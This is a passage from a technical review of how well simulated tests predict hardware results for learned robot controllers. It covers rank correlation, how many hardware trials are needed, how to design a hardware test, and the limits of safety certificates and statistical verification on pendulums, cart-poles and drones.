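The simulator included the steering's delayed response, but its car always drove at the commanded speed. The real car had no speed feedback and usually went faster than commanded. This explains why the simulation could rank path tracking well but mission time less well, because tracking depends mainly on steering and mission time depends mainly on speed.

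With six unrelated entries, a correlation of 0.89 or higher would occur by chance about one time in 60. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this suggests, because the six combinations share three controllers. In most comparisons, one controller also strayed two to four times as far from the path as the others, which makes part of the ranking easy to predict.

The simulation and hardware results agreed for controllers but not for planners. In simulation, changing the planner altered the unevenness of the turning commands by at most 0.03 radians per second squared. On the car, the same change increased it by 0.14 to 0.84, depending on the controller. A designer relying on the simulation would have wrongly concluded that the choice of planner hardly affected smoothness.

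Saeed and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments with worse agreement between simulation and hardware. In one, on a racing car of the same scale, the simplest controller did best on hardware because the others took too long to compute their commands. In the other, the simulated and real success rates of nine navigation policies had a correlation of only 0.18, which rose to 0.844 after the experimenters tuned the simulator. Tuning can fit a simulator to the policies already tested, so such an improvement needs to be checked on new ones.

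### Counting the cost of a wrong ranking

A rank correlation treats every swap alike, whether the two controllers perform almost equally or very differently. Studies of robot arms often use rank violation instead. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) defines it for two policies i and j as

$$V_{ij} = \begin{cases}\left|R_i - R_j\right| & \text{if simulation puts them in the wrong order}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

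where R is the real success rate. The mean maximum rank violation takes the largest V for each policy and averages these values over all policies. As *SimFoundry* (2026) explains, the result is low if the simulator confuses only policies that perform similarly in reality.

The rank violation for the 2024 competition's hardware scores is 0.34 for the acrobot and 0.36 for the pendubot. The pendubot has the larger violation despite its better rank correlation, because its hardware scores differ more, which makes ranking EvolSAC above MC-PILCO a bigger mistake. Without MC-PILCO, the values fall to 0.21 for the acrobot and 0.18 for the pendubot.

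The Gemini study compared real success rates for eight versions of a robot policy with predictions from a video model that generates what the robot's cameras would show. The model ranked the versions accurately but underestimated their success rates. *Critical Interval MSE* (2026) notes that SIMPLER, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, also tracks real performance closely after careful tuning.

In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), simulation ranked the two policies correctly in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, the first policy succeeded in 40 per cent of real trials and 37.5 per cent of simulated ones, and the second in 35 and 73.75 per cent. The rank violation is 0.05 because the real success rates were so close. But the second policy's simulated rate was more than double its real one, so a low rank violation does not mean the predicted rates are accurate.

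How well a simulator predicts hardware results can also depend on the outcome measured. *MANIGUARD* (2026) compared three policies in four settings and found a correlation of 0.91 between simulated and real task success. For the rate of safety violations, such as knocking an object over, the correlation was only 0.09, although the same unsafe behaviour appeared in both simulation and reality.

### What makes a simulated score informative

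The clearest requirement is that the simulated score and the hardware result come from the same policy. A team that retrains or retunes its policy for the machine should calculate the simulated score again. For MC-PILCO, this would have meant testing the hardware-trained policy in the organisers' simulator, though a low score might only have shown that the simulator differed from the machine.

The score should also cover the errors present on the machine, at their measured size. An engineer who has measured a delay of 15 ms can learn more from the success rate at 15 and 25 ms than from an average over 21 levels. Separate results for each kind of error are therefore more useful than a composite score, and they should be given in units such as milliseconds or grams. A few tests should apply the measured errors together.

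An engineer can check whether the simulator models the physical effects that determine a given performance measure. On the pendulum, a simulator without back-EMF may still rank controllers correctly for balancing, where the arm moves slowly, but is a poor basis for comparing swing-up times.

A score becomes less informative when designers optimise for it. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) warns that even minor differences between simulation and reality can prevent improvements in a simulated metric from carrying over to the robot. EvolSAC's last training stage carried this risk because it raised the competition's own performance score. The final test is fairer if it includes perturbations that were not used in training or tuning.

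Finally, checking whether a score predicts hardware results takes more controllers than a competition final provides. With ten unrelated entries, a rank correlation of about 0.56 or higher would occur by chance one time in 20. Each controller also needs enough hardware runs. If its true success rate is 80 per cent, the rate measured over ten runs is typically off by about 13 percentage points, and over 25 runs by about 8. According to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), robot-arm studies usually compare policies with only 20 to 30 real trials. The paper proposes combining real and simulated trials to get more reliable estimates, which would suit a desktop pendulum because both kinds of trial are easy to run.

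## How to run and read a hardware test

An engineer needs a hardware test with a trustworthy result to compare a simulated prediction with reality. Decisions made before the first run largely determine what a few dozen runs can establish, and most of these decisions are hard to correct afterwards.

### Before the first run

The experimenter first writes down the claim and a rule that separates success from failure. For example, the claim might be that the policy swings a hanging pendulum to within 10 degrees of upright within 5 seconds and keeps it there for another 20 seconds, in at least 90 per cent of runs. The rule should also cover awkward cases, such as a pendulum that falls and swings back up, or an encoder that disconnects halfway through a run. Without a precise rule, observers can disagree about the same run. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and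 colleagues (2024) report that three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two called this a failure and one called it a success.

They also suggest measuring how close each run comes to breaking the rule. For the 10-degree limit, this margin is 10 degrees minus the largest tilt after the swing-up. Two policies can both succeed in all ten runs even if one has 8 degrees to spare and the other has half a degree.

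Next, the experimenter freezes the policy, including its filters, voltage limits and control rate. Training programs save many versions of a policy, and its behaviour can keep changing after the reward has levelled off. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) describes the usual way of choosing among these versions as largely ad hoc. To avoid choosing by hardware results, the experimenter can take the last version or the one that does best in a stated simulation test.

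A classical baseline shows whether the task needs a learned controller. It should get the same sensors, filters, voltage limits and number of tuning runs as the policy. An engineer who used 50 hardware runs to adjust the policy should also use 50 to tune the LQR or PD controller. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) presents a careful method for this tuning. It adjusts a linear controller on a physical Furuta pendulum, using one run per adjustment and avoiding gains that it predicts to be unsafe. The tuned controller oscillated much less than the initial one.

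The last decision before testing is which conditions to include. A reasonable set for a small pendulum is:

- **Starting states:** hanging still, hanging but swinging, with the arm off centre, and near upright at several tilts.
- **Added mass:** small weights at a marked point on the pendulum, increased until the controller fails.
- **Added delay:** a software buffer that holds back each measurement by 5, 10 or 20 ms, on top of the delay already in the loop.
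- **Noise:** random errors of a stated size in the measured angles and the motor voltage.
- **Pushes:** a small weight on a string, released from a measured height so that it hits the pendulum equally hard each time.

To measure the robustness gap, the tester increases each disturbance until the controller fails on hardware, repeats the same series in simulation, and compares the levels at which it failed. A few runs should also combine disturbances.

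A hardware test should start every controller from the same set of states. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two shirt-folding policies that succeeded in 72 and 80 per cent of runs. Both always succeeded from three of the five starting arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. If one policy had started from the easy arrangements more often, it would have looked much better than the other.

### During the test

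Motors warm up and screws work loose during a session, so running all of one controller's trials before the other's can make the second look worse. A better plan is to divide the session into blocks and, within each block, test each controller once under each condition, in random order. A script can choose the controller and hide the choice from the operator, so that the operator can't favour either controller when releasing the pendulum or judging a doubtful run.

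Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, shows why the order of tests matters. The experiment scored 1,340 attempts by four kinds of learned policy on a low-cost robot arm. Cowling shuffled the tests within each kind of policy but tested different kinds on different days, so the two best kinds ran in different light. This makes the comparison between them less certain.

Between runs, the operator returns the arm to the same angle, which also untwists the cable, and waits for the pendulum to hang still. If the controller instead starts each attempt from where the last one ended, the attempts are not independent. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robot tasks, recommends either counting an uninterrupted run as one observation or accounting for the dependence in the analysis. An hour of repeated swing-ups and balancing may therefore count as a single observation.

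The log should contain the time, encoder readings, commands, supply voltage and motor temperature at every step, because an operator's notes contain mistakes. Cowling compared the scores with the recordings and found that 27 of the 1,340 were wrong, including 16 failures scored as successes. The log can also show how far each failed run got, which helps with diagnosis because a pendulum that never reaches upright points to a different problem from one that arrives too fast to catch.

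An automatic stop should cut power when the arm nears its cable limit, moves too fast, or reverses at high voltage several times in a row. The machine should also have a manual switch. The open double pendulum has a capacitor bank that could keep supplying its motors after the power supply goes off, so its emergency button disconnects the motors from both. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) instead uses a safety monitor to supervise a neural-network controller on a Quanser Furuta pendulum. Any run in which a stop or a backup controller intervenes counts as a failure of the policy, even if the pendulum never falls.

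The final report should list every run, including any the experimenter discarded, and explain why those were discarded. Xu and Tran did this for their cart-pole, describing and plotting each controller's five runs separately. For the linear-trained controller, a count of successes alone would have hidden the constant shaking in the two runs that kept the pole up longest.

### Choosing a machine

Many laboratories own the same model of commercial Furuta pendulum, so they can repeat each other's tests. *An Educational Platform for Real-Time Control and Reinforcement Learning Experiments* (Ju, Lee and Lee) puts the cost of commercial teaching systems at thousands to tens of thousands of dollars. Products still differ in their details. The PendCon Advanced, used in *Joint parameter and state estimation for regularized time-discrete multibody dynamics* (2025), sends the pendulum's angle wirelessly.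 This removes the drag of a sensor cable, but the experimenter has to check whether the wireless link adds delay.

Ju and colleagues built a 3D-printed alternative for several tens of thousands of Korean won, or a few tens of dollars. It is about 17 cm tall, and its sensor wires pass through a slip ring (a rotating electrical contact) inside the hollow motor shaft, so the arm can turn without limit. The control loop runs at up to 2,000 steps per second and measures the motor current, which lets the controller regulate torque more directly. They trained a policy in a simulation that included friction and sensor noise, and it swung the real pendulum up and balanced it. At this price, a laboratory can build several copies and test whether a policy works on all of them.

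*Open Source Dual-Purpose Acrobot and Pendubot Platform* (Wiebe, Kumar and Shala, 2024) describes the double pendulum used in the RealAIGym competitions. Its motors have little friction, so either one can stay passive and serve as a sensor. The links come in lengths of 20 and 30 cm, and swapping them changes the difficulty. Wiebe and colleagues ran 1,575 simulated acrobot tests of each arrangement, spread over five controllers. With the longer link hanging below the shorter one, 634 swing-ups succeeded, compared with 382 with the links reversed. On the real machine, they measured a delay of 5 to 10 ms and noise in both the speeds and the motor torque.

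*KlaskTron*, by Ramachandran, Schulz and colleagues, describes a newer machine that plays Klask, a tabletop game in which each player uses a magnet under the board to move a peg and knock a ball into the opponent's goal. Motorised carriages replace the players' hands. The machine costs under 2,500 dollars, takes about 20 hours to build and resets itself between games. Two students independently retrained its policy and reached similar levels of play. The peg lags its magnet by about 4 mm when it changes direction. A learned model of the motors was essential for transfer.

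| Machine | Cost | Repeatability | Errors it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial Furuta pendulum | Thousands of dollars or more | Good between laboratories with the same model | Encoder steps, small delays, changes to a light pendulum |
| 3D-printed rotary pendulum | Tens of dollars | Depends on printing and assembly | Differences between copies, imperfect motor and sensors |
| Open double pendulum | Inexpensive parts, according to Wiebe and colleagues | Public design, software and test data | Joint friction, torque noise, delay |
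| KlaskTron | Under $2,500 | More than 30 games in a row without a hardware fault | Collisions, camera delay, magnetic slip, an unpredictable opponent |

A Furuta pendulum is the better choice for questions about balancing because the pendulum quickly falls after any loss of control. KlaskTron suits questions about collisions and opponents. Its pegs stay where they are when the controller does nothing, so a small delay reduces accuracy but doesn't end the run.

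### What the number of runs can show

Suppose a controller succeeds in all n runs. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the upper bound on the failure rate, with 95 per cent confidence:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Runs without failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
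| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The example claim of 90 per cent success therefore needs at least 29 runs without a failure. KlaskTron's 30 games without a hardware fault are still consistent with a fault rate of nearly one game in ten.

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a controller's failure rate is below 1 per cent takes 299 runs with no failures, or 473 runs with one failure. At 30 seconds for each run and reset, 299 runs take about two and a half hours, which is feasible on a desktop pendulum. But a controller needs a failure rate well below 1 per cent to have a good chance of passing. One that fails once in 200 runs on average would complete 299 runs without a failure only 22 per cent of the time. The bound applies only to the conditions tested. Three hundred runs with a cool motor and no added mass are little evidence of how the controller will perform with a warm motor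 and a heavier pendulum.

Comparing two controllers is harder still. In the 2024 acrobot final, MC-PILCO succeeded in 10 of 10 runs and AR-EAPO in 8 of 10. If the controllers were equally good, the two failures could have fallen anywhere among the 20 runs. The chance that both would belong to the same controller is

$$2\times\frac{\binom{10}{2}}{\binom{20}{2}} = 2\times\frac{45}{190} \approx 0.47$$

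If one controller succeeds in 10 out of 10 runs and another in 8 out of 10, Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.47, so a difference at least this large would occur almost half the time if the controllers were equally reliable. With 10 runs each, the second controller would have to fail five times for the p-value to drop below 0.05. With 30 runs each, the original percentages would be convincing, since 30 out of 30 against 24 out of 30 gives a p-value of 0.02.

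Cowling measured this variation by testing the same policies twice. Across twelve pairs of ten-run tests, the number of successes differed by two on average, so the same policy can easily succeed 10 times in one test and 8 in the other.

Detecting a small difference between policies takes far more runs. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a test needs about 356 independent trials per policy to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a success rate of 60 per cent from one of 70 per cent.

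Sequential tests let the experimenter check the results after every run and stop early. The survey describes one that reduces the number of trials by up to 32 per cent. Repeating an ordinary test after each run and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 is not valid, because each extra check adds another chance of a false positive.

### Why one policy is not enough

A number called the seed determines the random choices made in training, such as the network's initial weights and the simulated starting states. Two policies trained with the same code and settings but different seeds can behave quite differently, so repeated runs of one do not show how the other behaves.

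Let S be the number of seeds, n the number of runs for each, and q the true success rate of the policy from a given seed. The variance of the average success rate is then

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{S} + \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[q(1-q)\right]}{S\,n}$$

More runs per policy reduce only the second term. Suppose 60 per cent of training runs produce a policy that always works and 40 per cent produce one that never does. Testing one policy 100 times gives a measured success rate of either 100 or 0 per cent. Splitting the same 100 runs evenly among ten policies reduces the typical error from 49 percentage points to 15.

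In Cowling's results, four versions of a policy called SmolVLA, trained on the same 50 demonstrations with different seeds, succeeded 3, 9, 3 and 6 times in ten, but with another policy, ACT, the differences between seeds were mostly no larger than chance would produce. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) reports that four SmolVLA policies, trained on 200 demonstrations with different seeds, started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of ten attempts. Their prediction errors on demonstrations not used in training differed by only about 1 per cent, so the usual offline check did not reveal the problem.

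These policies learned from human demonstrations, but policies trained by reinforcement learning in simulation show similar differences. In *Dexterous Robotic Manipulation using Deep Reinforcement Learning and Knowledge Transfer* (2022), the seed that did best in simulation did relatively poorly on the real robot. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* offers a possible reason. Some of its seeds learned to turn a peg by dropping it above the hole and catching it again, which worked in simulation but needed timing too precise for the hardware.

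That project trained several seeds and kept the one that succeeded most often in simulation with random errors added to its commands. This selection is legitimate because it uses no hardware results, but a hardware test of the selected policy doesn't show how well a typical seed performs. To find out how well the selection works, the experimenter would have to repeat the training and selection several times and test each selected policy.

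If a hardware test is meant to support a claim about one finished controller, all the runs should go to that controller. If the claim is about a training method, the number of seeds matters most, and the table of upper bounds applies with seeds in place of runs. If the policies from five seeds all work, as many as 45 per cent of future training runs could still produce one that doesn't. Failures can be informative even with few seeds. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2025) tested three seeds per method on a humanoid robot with added weight, walking on soft ground. All three policies trained with domain randomization collapsed, so bad luck in a single training run is an unlikely explanation.

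### Adding simulated runs

Simulated runs are cheap but biased. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* describes a method, SureSim, that uses hardware runs to correct the bias. In its simpler version, the steps are:

1. Draw starting states at random from the range of interest. Run the policy from n of them on the machine and from the same n in simulation.
2. Average the differences between the real and simulated scores. This is the correction.
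3. Run the policy in simulation from many more random starting states, N in all, and average the scores.
4. Add the correction to this average.

With Y for a real score and f for a simulated one, both between 0 and 1, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j$$

Suppose the pendulum controller succeeds from 80 per cent of the paired starting states on hardware and 90 per cent of them in simulation, and from 88 per cent of the additional states tested only in simulation. The hardware success rate on the paired states is 10 percentage points lower than the simulated rate, so the estimated hardware success rate is 88 − 10 = 78 per cent.

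To get a 95 per cent interval, the experimenter calculates one interval for the correction and another for the simulated average, then adds the two lower ends together and the two upper ends together. The two intervals' chances of error must total 5 per cent. Giving the correction about nine-tenths of this works well because it is estimated from far fewer runs. A poor simulator makes the combined interval wider, but the interval is still valid provided that the starting states are random and the formula for each interval holds for small samples.

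The saving depends on how well the simulator predicts which starting states will succeed for this policy. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, analyse a closely related method. If ρ is the correlation between paired real and simulated scores and simulated runs are unlimited, the number of hardware runs needed for the same precision falls from n to

$$n\,(1-\rho^2)$$

A correlation of 0.3 therefore reduces 100 hardware runs to 91, a correlation of 0.6 reduces them to 64, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces them to 19. The savings are smaller when the interval must be valid for small samples. In tests on a robot arm with 60 paired scores, SureSim saved over 25 per cent of hardware trials at a correlation of 0.72, over 20 per cent at 0.59, and none at about −0.05.

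Luo and colleagues also tested a four-legged robot with a policy trained in simulation. The correlation between real and simulated errors in following speed commands was only 0.07, so simulation saved no hardware runs. They then used 50 of their 200 paired runs to learn a mapping from simulated to real errors, which raised the correlation to 0.62. By their formula, 145 paired runs would then be as precise as 200 hardware runs alone. But learning the mapping took another 50, for a total of 195. The mapping reduced the reported variance by only about 6 per cent, which fits this smaller saving.

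Averaging several simulated runs around each real starting state can raise the correlation between simulated and real results. SureSim used 20 slightly different simulated positions for each real one. For a pendulum, the simulated runs could vary the starting angle and sensor noise.

None of this helps much with rare failures. If the policy succeeds in every simulated run, the simulated score is always 1, so the differences Y − f vary exactly as much as the real scores. Simulation then cannot reduce the 299 runs needed to show a failure rate below 1 per cent.

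### How a test can mislead

Tuning on the test machine makes the final score too optimistic. If ten policies each have a true success rate of 80 per cent and the engineer tests each one ten times, there is a 68 per cent chance that at least one succeeds all ten times. Cowling chose a training recipe after a pilot policy succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts. A separately trained policy with the same recipe and demonstrations scored 6 in its first test and 8 in its second. The remedy is to choose the policy first and then run a new test, preferably on another copy of the machine.

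Friction compensation, which uses a motor to cancel friction in a joint, can make the task easier. Wiebe and colleagues used it on both joints of the acrobot, including the shoulder, which is supposed to be passive. In their simulations, one controller failed to swing the acrobot up after small changes in the shoulder's dry friction, so compensation may determine whether a controller succeeds. A report should state which joints receive it and how much torque it adds, and include some runs without it.

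Heat and wear change the machine during the test. The resistance of copper windings rises by about 0.4 per cent per degree, so a motor that warms by 30 degrees loses roughly a tenth of its standstill torque at a given voltage. Repeating a few baseline runs at the start, middle and end of each session will reveal this drift. Kress-Gazit and colleagues found a much larger change after reorganising their laboratory. A policy that had succeeded in 13 of 20 runs failed in all eight runs of a repeat test from the same starting arrangements.

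Disturbances can also be too gentle to distinguish a robust controller from a fragile one. Wiebe and colleagues showed that their LQR controller kept the pendubot upright when someone pushed it with a stick, but the strength of the pushes is unknown, so they cannot be compared with those in other experiments. If every controller withstands every push, the experimenter should increase the force to find the controllers' limits.

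A video of a successful run proves only that the controller can succeed. A controller that fails four times in five still has an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and the video may show only that success. A continuous recording of the whole session, with a visible run number, is much better evidence.

Averages mislead when runs either succeed well or fail completely. AR-EAPO's average of 0.34 in the acrobot final combines eight good runs with two zeros. A report should give the success count separately from the scores of the successful runs. Separating out complete failures can also change the diagnosis. When Cowling increased the number of demonstrations from 50 to 100, SmolVLA's successes fell from 21 to 14 out of 40 attempts. Among attempts in which the arm moved, the success rate fell only from 66 to 61 per cent. Most of the decline came from an increase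 in attempts in which the arm never started.

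## What hardware tests show about safety claims

Developers make three kinds of safety claim about learned controllers: that the policy respects its limits in simulation, that a certificate covers it for a whole set of models, or that it is safe on the machine. Evidence for either of the first two does not by itself support the third.

On a Furuta pendulum, the limits might be the arm angle at which the cable tightens and a maximum arm speed. Reinforcement learning usually handles limits through a cost c_t, for example 1 for each step outside the limits and 0 otherwise. The policy then has to satisfy

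$$C_p(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le d$$

for a model p and a budget d. This is an average, so a policy can satisfy it and still break the limits in some runs.

Respecting limits can be hard even in simulation. *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* (Glossop, 2022) compared five learning methods on a simulated cart-pole. Safe-control-gym is a set of simulated test machines that records broken limits and adds disturbances. Its developers divide safety into respecting limits and being robust. One method was PPO with an added safety layer that corrects each command that would break a limit. It did badly without any disturbance because the layer could handle only one limit at a time, and the task limited both the cart's position and the pole's angle.

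Glossop then tested the other four methods for robustness. Plain PPO tolerated sudden, lasting changes in the motor force best, even though two of the others train against an adversary. SAC sometimes scored better under large disturbances, but only because it dropped the pole quickly and so had less time to collect penalties.

### What a certificate covers

Let P be a set of models, X₀ a set of starting states and S the states within the limits. A certificate for policy π is the statement

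$$\text{for all } p \in P \text{ and all } x_0 \in X_0:\quad x_t \in S \ \text{ for } 0 \le t \le T$$

where x_t is the state that model p reaches at time t under π. A disk margin supports a similar statement about stability, with P containing every combination of gain and phase error inside the disk.

To conclude from the certificate that the real machine is safe, an engineer must also establish that the model describing it, p*, belongs to P and that the machine starts in X₀. If the machine has a delay of 20 ms and no model in P includes delay, the certificate is still true but doesn't apply to that machine. No calculation on the simulator can establish these conditions, because they concern the hardware.

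If the machine starts in X₀ and breaks a limit in a hardware test, either the premise that it belongs to P is false or the proof contains a mistake. A successful run is weaker evidence about the premise, because a machine outside P may also stay upright.

As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, derive how far the real cost can exceed the simulated one:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \le \mathbb{E}_p\left[C_p(\pi)\right] + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[D]$$

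D is the distance between the next states that the simulator and the real machine produce from the same state and command. L is the most that the expected future cost can change per unit of distance between states. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of D is 99L, so a small error at each step can allow a large extra cost. More simulated runs improve the estimate of the first term on the right but don't change the second.

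Measuring D requires data from the real machine. To train without such data, As and colleagues replaced D with the disagreement among randomized simulators. Their method adds this disagreement to the cost, so the policy learns to avoid states where the simulators' predictions differ. They report that the resulting policies stayed within their limits on two real robots. But the substitute works only if the real machine resembles the simulators. If all the simulators leave out the delay, the disagreement among them won't reflect the resulting error.

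### Verification by random sampling

Proving a certificate for every starting state is difficult when the policy is a neural network. Statistical verification replaces "all" with "nearly all". It draws random scenarios, each a starting state with a sequence of disturbances, and simulates the policy in each. If enough scenarios pass and none fails, then with confidence 1 − δ

$$\Pr(\text{a limit is broken or the score is below } \beta) \le \varepsilon$$

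where β is a minimum score. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, built this check into training. Their pipeline, published in August 2026, works as follows:

1. Calculate a linear controller from a linear model, together with an ellipsoid of starting states from which it provably stays within the limits on that model.
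2. Train a network on scenarios from the ellipsoid with an evolution strategy, which tries random changes to the weights and moves toward the better ones.
3. Test the network on new random scenarios. If any fails, add it to the training set and train again.
4. If none fails, enlarge the ellipsoid along one axis and repeat until no axis can grow.

They set both ε and δ to 1 per cent, which would require 459 successful scenarios by the formula for hardware runs without a failure. But the pipeline may need many attempts, and each one gives an inadequate policy another chance to pass. If the 1 per cent applies separately to each of 20 attempts, the chance of accepting an inadequate policy could reach 18 per cent.

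The final ellipsoid was 6.14 times the size of the first for a cart-pole and 224 times for a quadrotor drone. If these figures are volumes, each axis grew by about 57 per cent on average on both machines, because the cart-pole has four state variables and the quadrotor has twelve. The enlarged ellipsoid has a weaker guarantee, since it allows up to 1 per cent of scenarios to fail, whereas the original covers every starting state for the linear model.

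Four versions of SAC, all trained with domain randomization, did not pass. On the cart-pole's original ellipsoid, they broke a limit in 2.6 to 13.7 per cent of scenarios.

Curcio and colleagues then tested three controllers on a Quanser cart-pole at 50 commands per second: the linear one, a plain network, and a network trained with noise in its measurements and commands. In some runs, a powerful fan blew at the machine. The table gives the time each controller took to settle in a 20-second run, so a value of 20 may mean that the controller did not settle.

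| Controller | Start at 0.10 m | Start at 0.20 m | Start at 0.28 m | 0.10 m, fan | 0.20 m, fan | 0.28 m, fan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 19.1 s | 20.0 s | 19.3 s | 18.4 s | 19.4 s | 2.4 s |
| Plain network | 15.4 s | 14.0 s | 18.8 s | 18.2 s | 19.0 s | 20.0 s |
| Network trained with noise | 1.2 s | 1.4 s | 1.7 s | 1.4 s | 1.7 s | 1.2 s |

Both networks had passed verification without breaking any limits, and their lowest simulated scores were almost equal, at 448 for the plain network and 445 for the other. The verification results therefore did not indicate that one would settle about ten times faster on the machine. The paper does not state how many runs each entry represents.

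On the real quadrotor, the linear controller failed when the fan was on, despite its mathematical certificate. Both networks completed the course. Curcio and colleagues attribute the linear controller's failure mainly to the difference between the model and the drone.

Curcio and colleagues also tested networks from the first stage of the pipeline, which had passed verification only on the original ellipsoid. The network trained without noise failed to stabilise the real cart-pole. This may be a case of a verified policy failing on hardware, but they don't report whether the run started inside the ellipsoid. They conclude that a larger verified region is essential for transfer. Their cart-pole result doesn't support so strong a claim, because the first-stage network trained with noise completed the task, though less steadily than the final one.

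The experiment also cannot show that passing verification predicts success on hardware, because Curcio and colleagues ran only verified or certified controllers on the machines and did not test the SAC policies there.

### Very small policies on real machines

Cao, Curcio and colleagues put the same kind of verification to a harder test in *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (October 2026). They looked for networks small enough for a cheap microcontroller, with two hidden layers of 2 to 32 neurons each. The programs took up between 0.5 and 7.5 kilobytes, and the slowest needed 0.26 ms to calculate a command. Training a small network directly helps with certification, because compressing a large verified network changes its commands, and the certificate no longer applies.

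Cao and colleagues compared an evolution strategy with SAC, each with and without a fixed linear controller whose commands the network corrects. They trained networks of five sizes with each method, at both 50 and 100 commands per second. For verification, they again set both ε and δ to 1 per cent. For each method and rate, they took the verified policy that performed best in simulation and ran it on the real cart-pole, starting 0.28 metres from the target.

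| Method | Verified at 50 Hz | Real cart-pole at 50 Hz | Verified at 100 Hz | Real cart-pole at 100 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0 of 5 | Not tested | 1 of 5 | Severe instability |
| SAC with linear controller | 3 of 5 | Persistent oscillation | 2 of 5 | Stronger oscillation |
| Evolution strategy with linear controller | 5 of 5 | Slight oscillation | 5 of 5 | Sustained oscillation |
| Evolution strategy | 5 of 5 | Stable | 5 of 5 | Stable |

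A policy that had passed verification in simulation at 100 Hz was unstable on the real cart-pole. It is less clear how much this counts against its certificate, because Cao and colleagues verified the SAC policies only for staying within the limits, and only for starts inside the original ellipsoid. They do not report whether a start at 0.28 metres lies inside it. The oscillating policies may also have stayed within the limits.

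The quadrotor results are harder to dismiss. The evolution strategy with a linear controller passed verification for all five network sizes at both 50 and 100 Hz, and on average it had larger verified regions and higher guaranteed scores than the evolution strategy alone. On the real quadrotor, its policies crashed at both rates. The evolution strategy alone, which had passed verification for three sizes at 50 Hz and four at 100 Hz, completed the course. Two months earlier, Curcio and colleagues had proposed using the size of the verified region to predict transfer, and these results are evidence against doing so.

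If the certificates had applied to the real quadrotor, each policy would have had at most a 1 per cent chance of failing in a single flight. Even allowing another 1 per cent for a mistaken certificate, two crashes in two flights would happen less than one time in a thousand. It is much more likely that the certificates did not apply to the real quadrotor. Cao and colleagues similarly attribute the linear controller's poor performance to differences between the machine and its model. The problem did not show up in a detailed simulator from the drone's manufacturer either, where the policies that later crashed had done better than the plain ones.

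The simulated sensor noise may partly explain the oscillation on the cart-pole. It multiplied each measurement by a random factor, typically within 5 per cent of 1, so it almost disappeared when the pole was upright and still. Encoder steps stay the same size in that position. They also disturb the estimated speed twice as much at 100 Hz as at 50 Hz, which would fit the stronger oscillation at the higher rate. Cao and colleagues did not test this explanation, but adding encoder steps to the simulator and repeating the verification would do so.

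### A backup controller tested only in simulation

Some designs do not rely on the learned policy to be safe. They add a backup controller that overrides it when necessary. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, tested such a design in simulation in May 2026. Their policy chooses both the motor command and how long to hold it, from 0.05 to 0.4 seconds on a one-metre pendulum, to reduce the number of updates. Before each command takes effect, the program predicts the tilt at the end of the holding time τ:

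$$\hat\alpha = \alpha + \tau\dot\alpha + \tfrac{1}{2}\tau^2\ddot\alpha_{\text{lin}}$$

The last term uses the acceleration from the linear equations. If the predicted tilt exceeds a threshold, an LQR controller takes over and holds its own command for only 0.05 seconds. The threshold is 1.9 degrees below the tilt at which LQR would need more than the motor's full torque.

Haroon and colleagues prove that, on the linear model, a quadratic measure of the distance from upright does not increase under any backup command, provided that the motor is not at its limit. They note that the tilt itself can still grow for a while as other parts of the measure shrink, and that the proof does not by itself cover the nonlinear pendulum. The calculation also assumes the nominal mass.

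A robustness test changed the simulated mass while the program still assumed the nominal value. At 0.7 times the nominal mass, the backup controller intervened on an average of 30.5 per cent of steps, because a lighter pendulum accelerates more for the same torque and the prediction underestimated its motion. The rate varied greatly between runs, probably because the policy needed no intervention when it started near upright but constant intervention from larger tilts. The pendulum remained stable in all 100 runs, but the average holding time dropped from 0.396 to 0.246 seconds. At 1.3 times the nominal mass, the intervention rate was 5 per cent.

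Domain randomization almost removed the problem. Haroon and colleagues trained another policy while varying the mass between 0.6 and 1.4 times its nominal value. With the mass at 0.7 times nominal, the backup controller never had to intervene.

These runs support a safety claim only for the policy and its backup together, since a policy that needs correcting on nearly a third of steps is not safe on its own. Testing with a wrong mass does not show whether the combination would protect a real pendulum, where the prediction needs an accurate speed estimate from encoder steps and the backup must act in time. At 1 radian per second, the pendulum crosses the 1.9-degree margin in 33 ms, which is less than the shortest holding time. The design would need a much shorter holding time on the Quanser Furuta pendulum, where an uncorrected tilt doubles in 50 ms.

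A hardware test could use a lighter pendulum rod and record how often the backup intervenes, the tilt at each handover, and how many interventions are too late or unnecessary. It should also record the change in voltage at each handover, since a sudden reversal broke a wheel on Xu and Tran's cart-pole.

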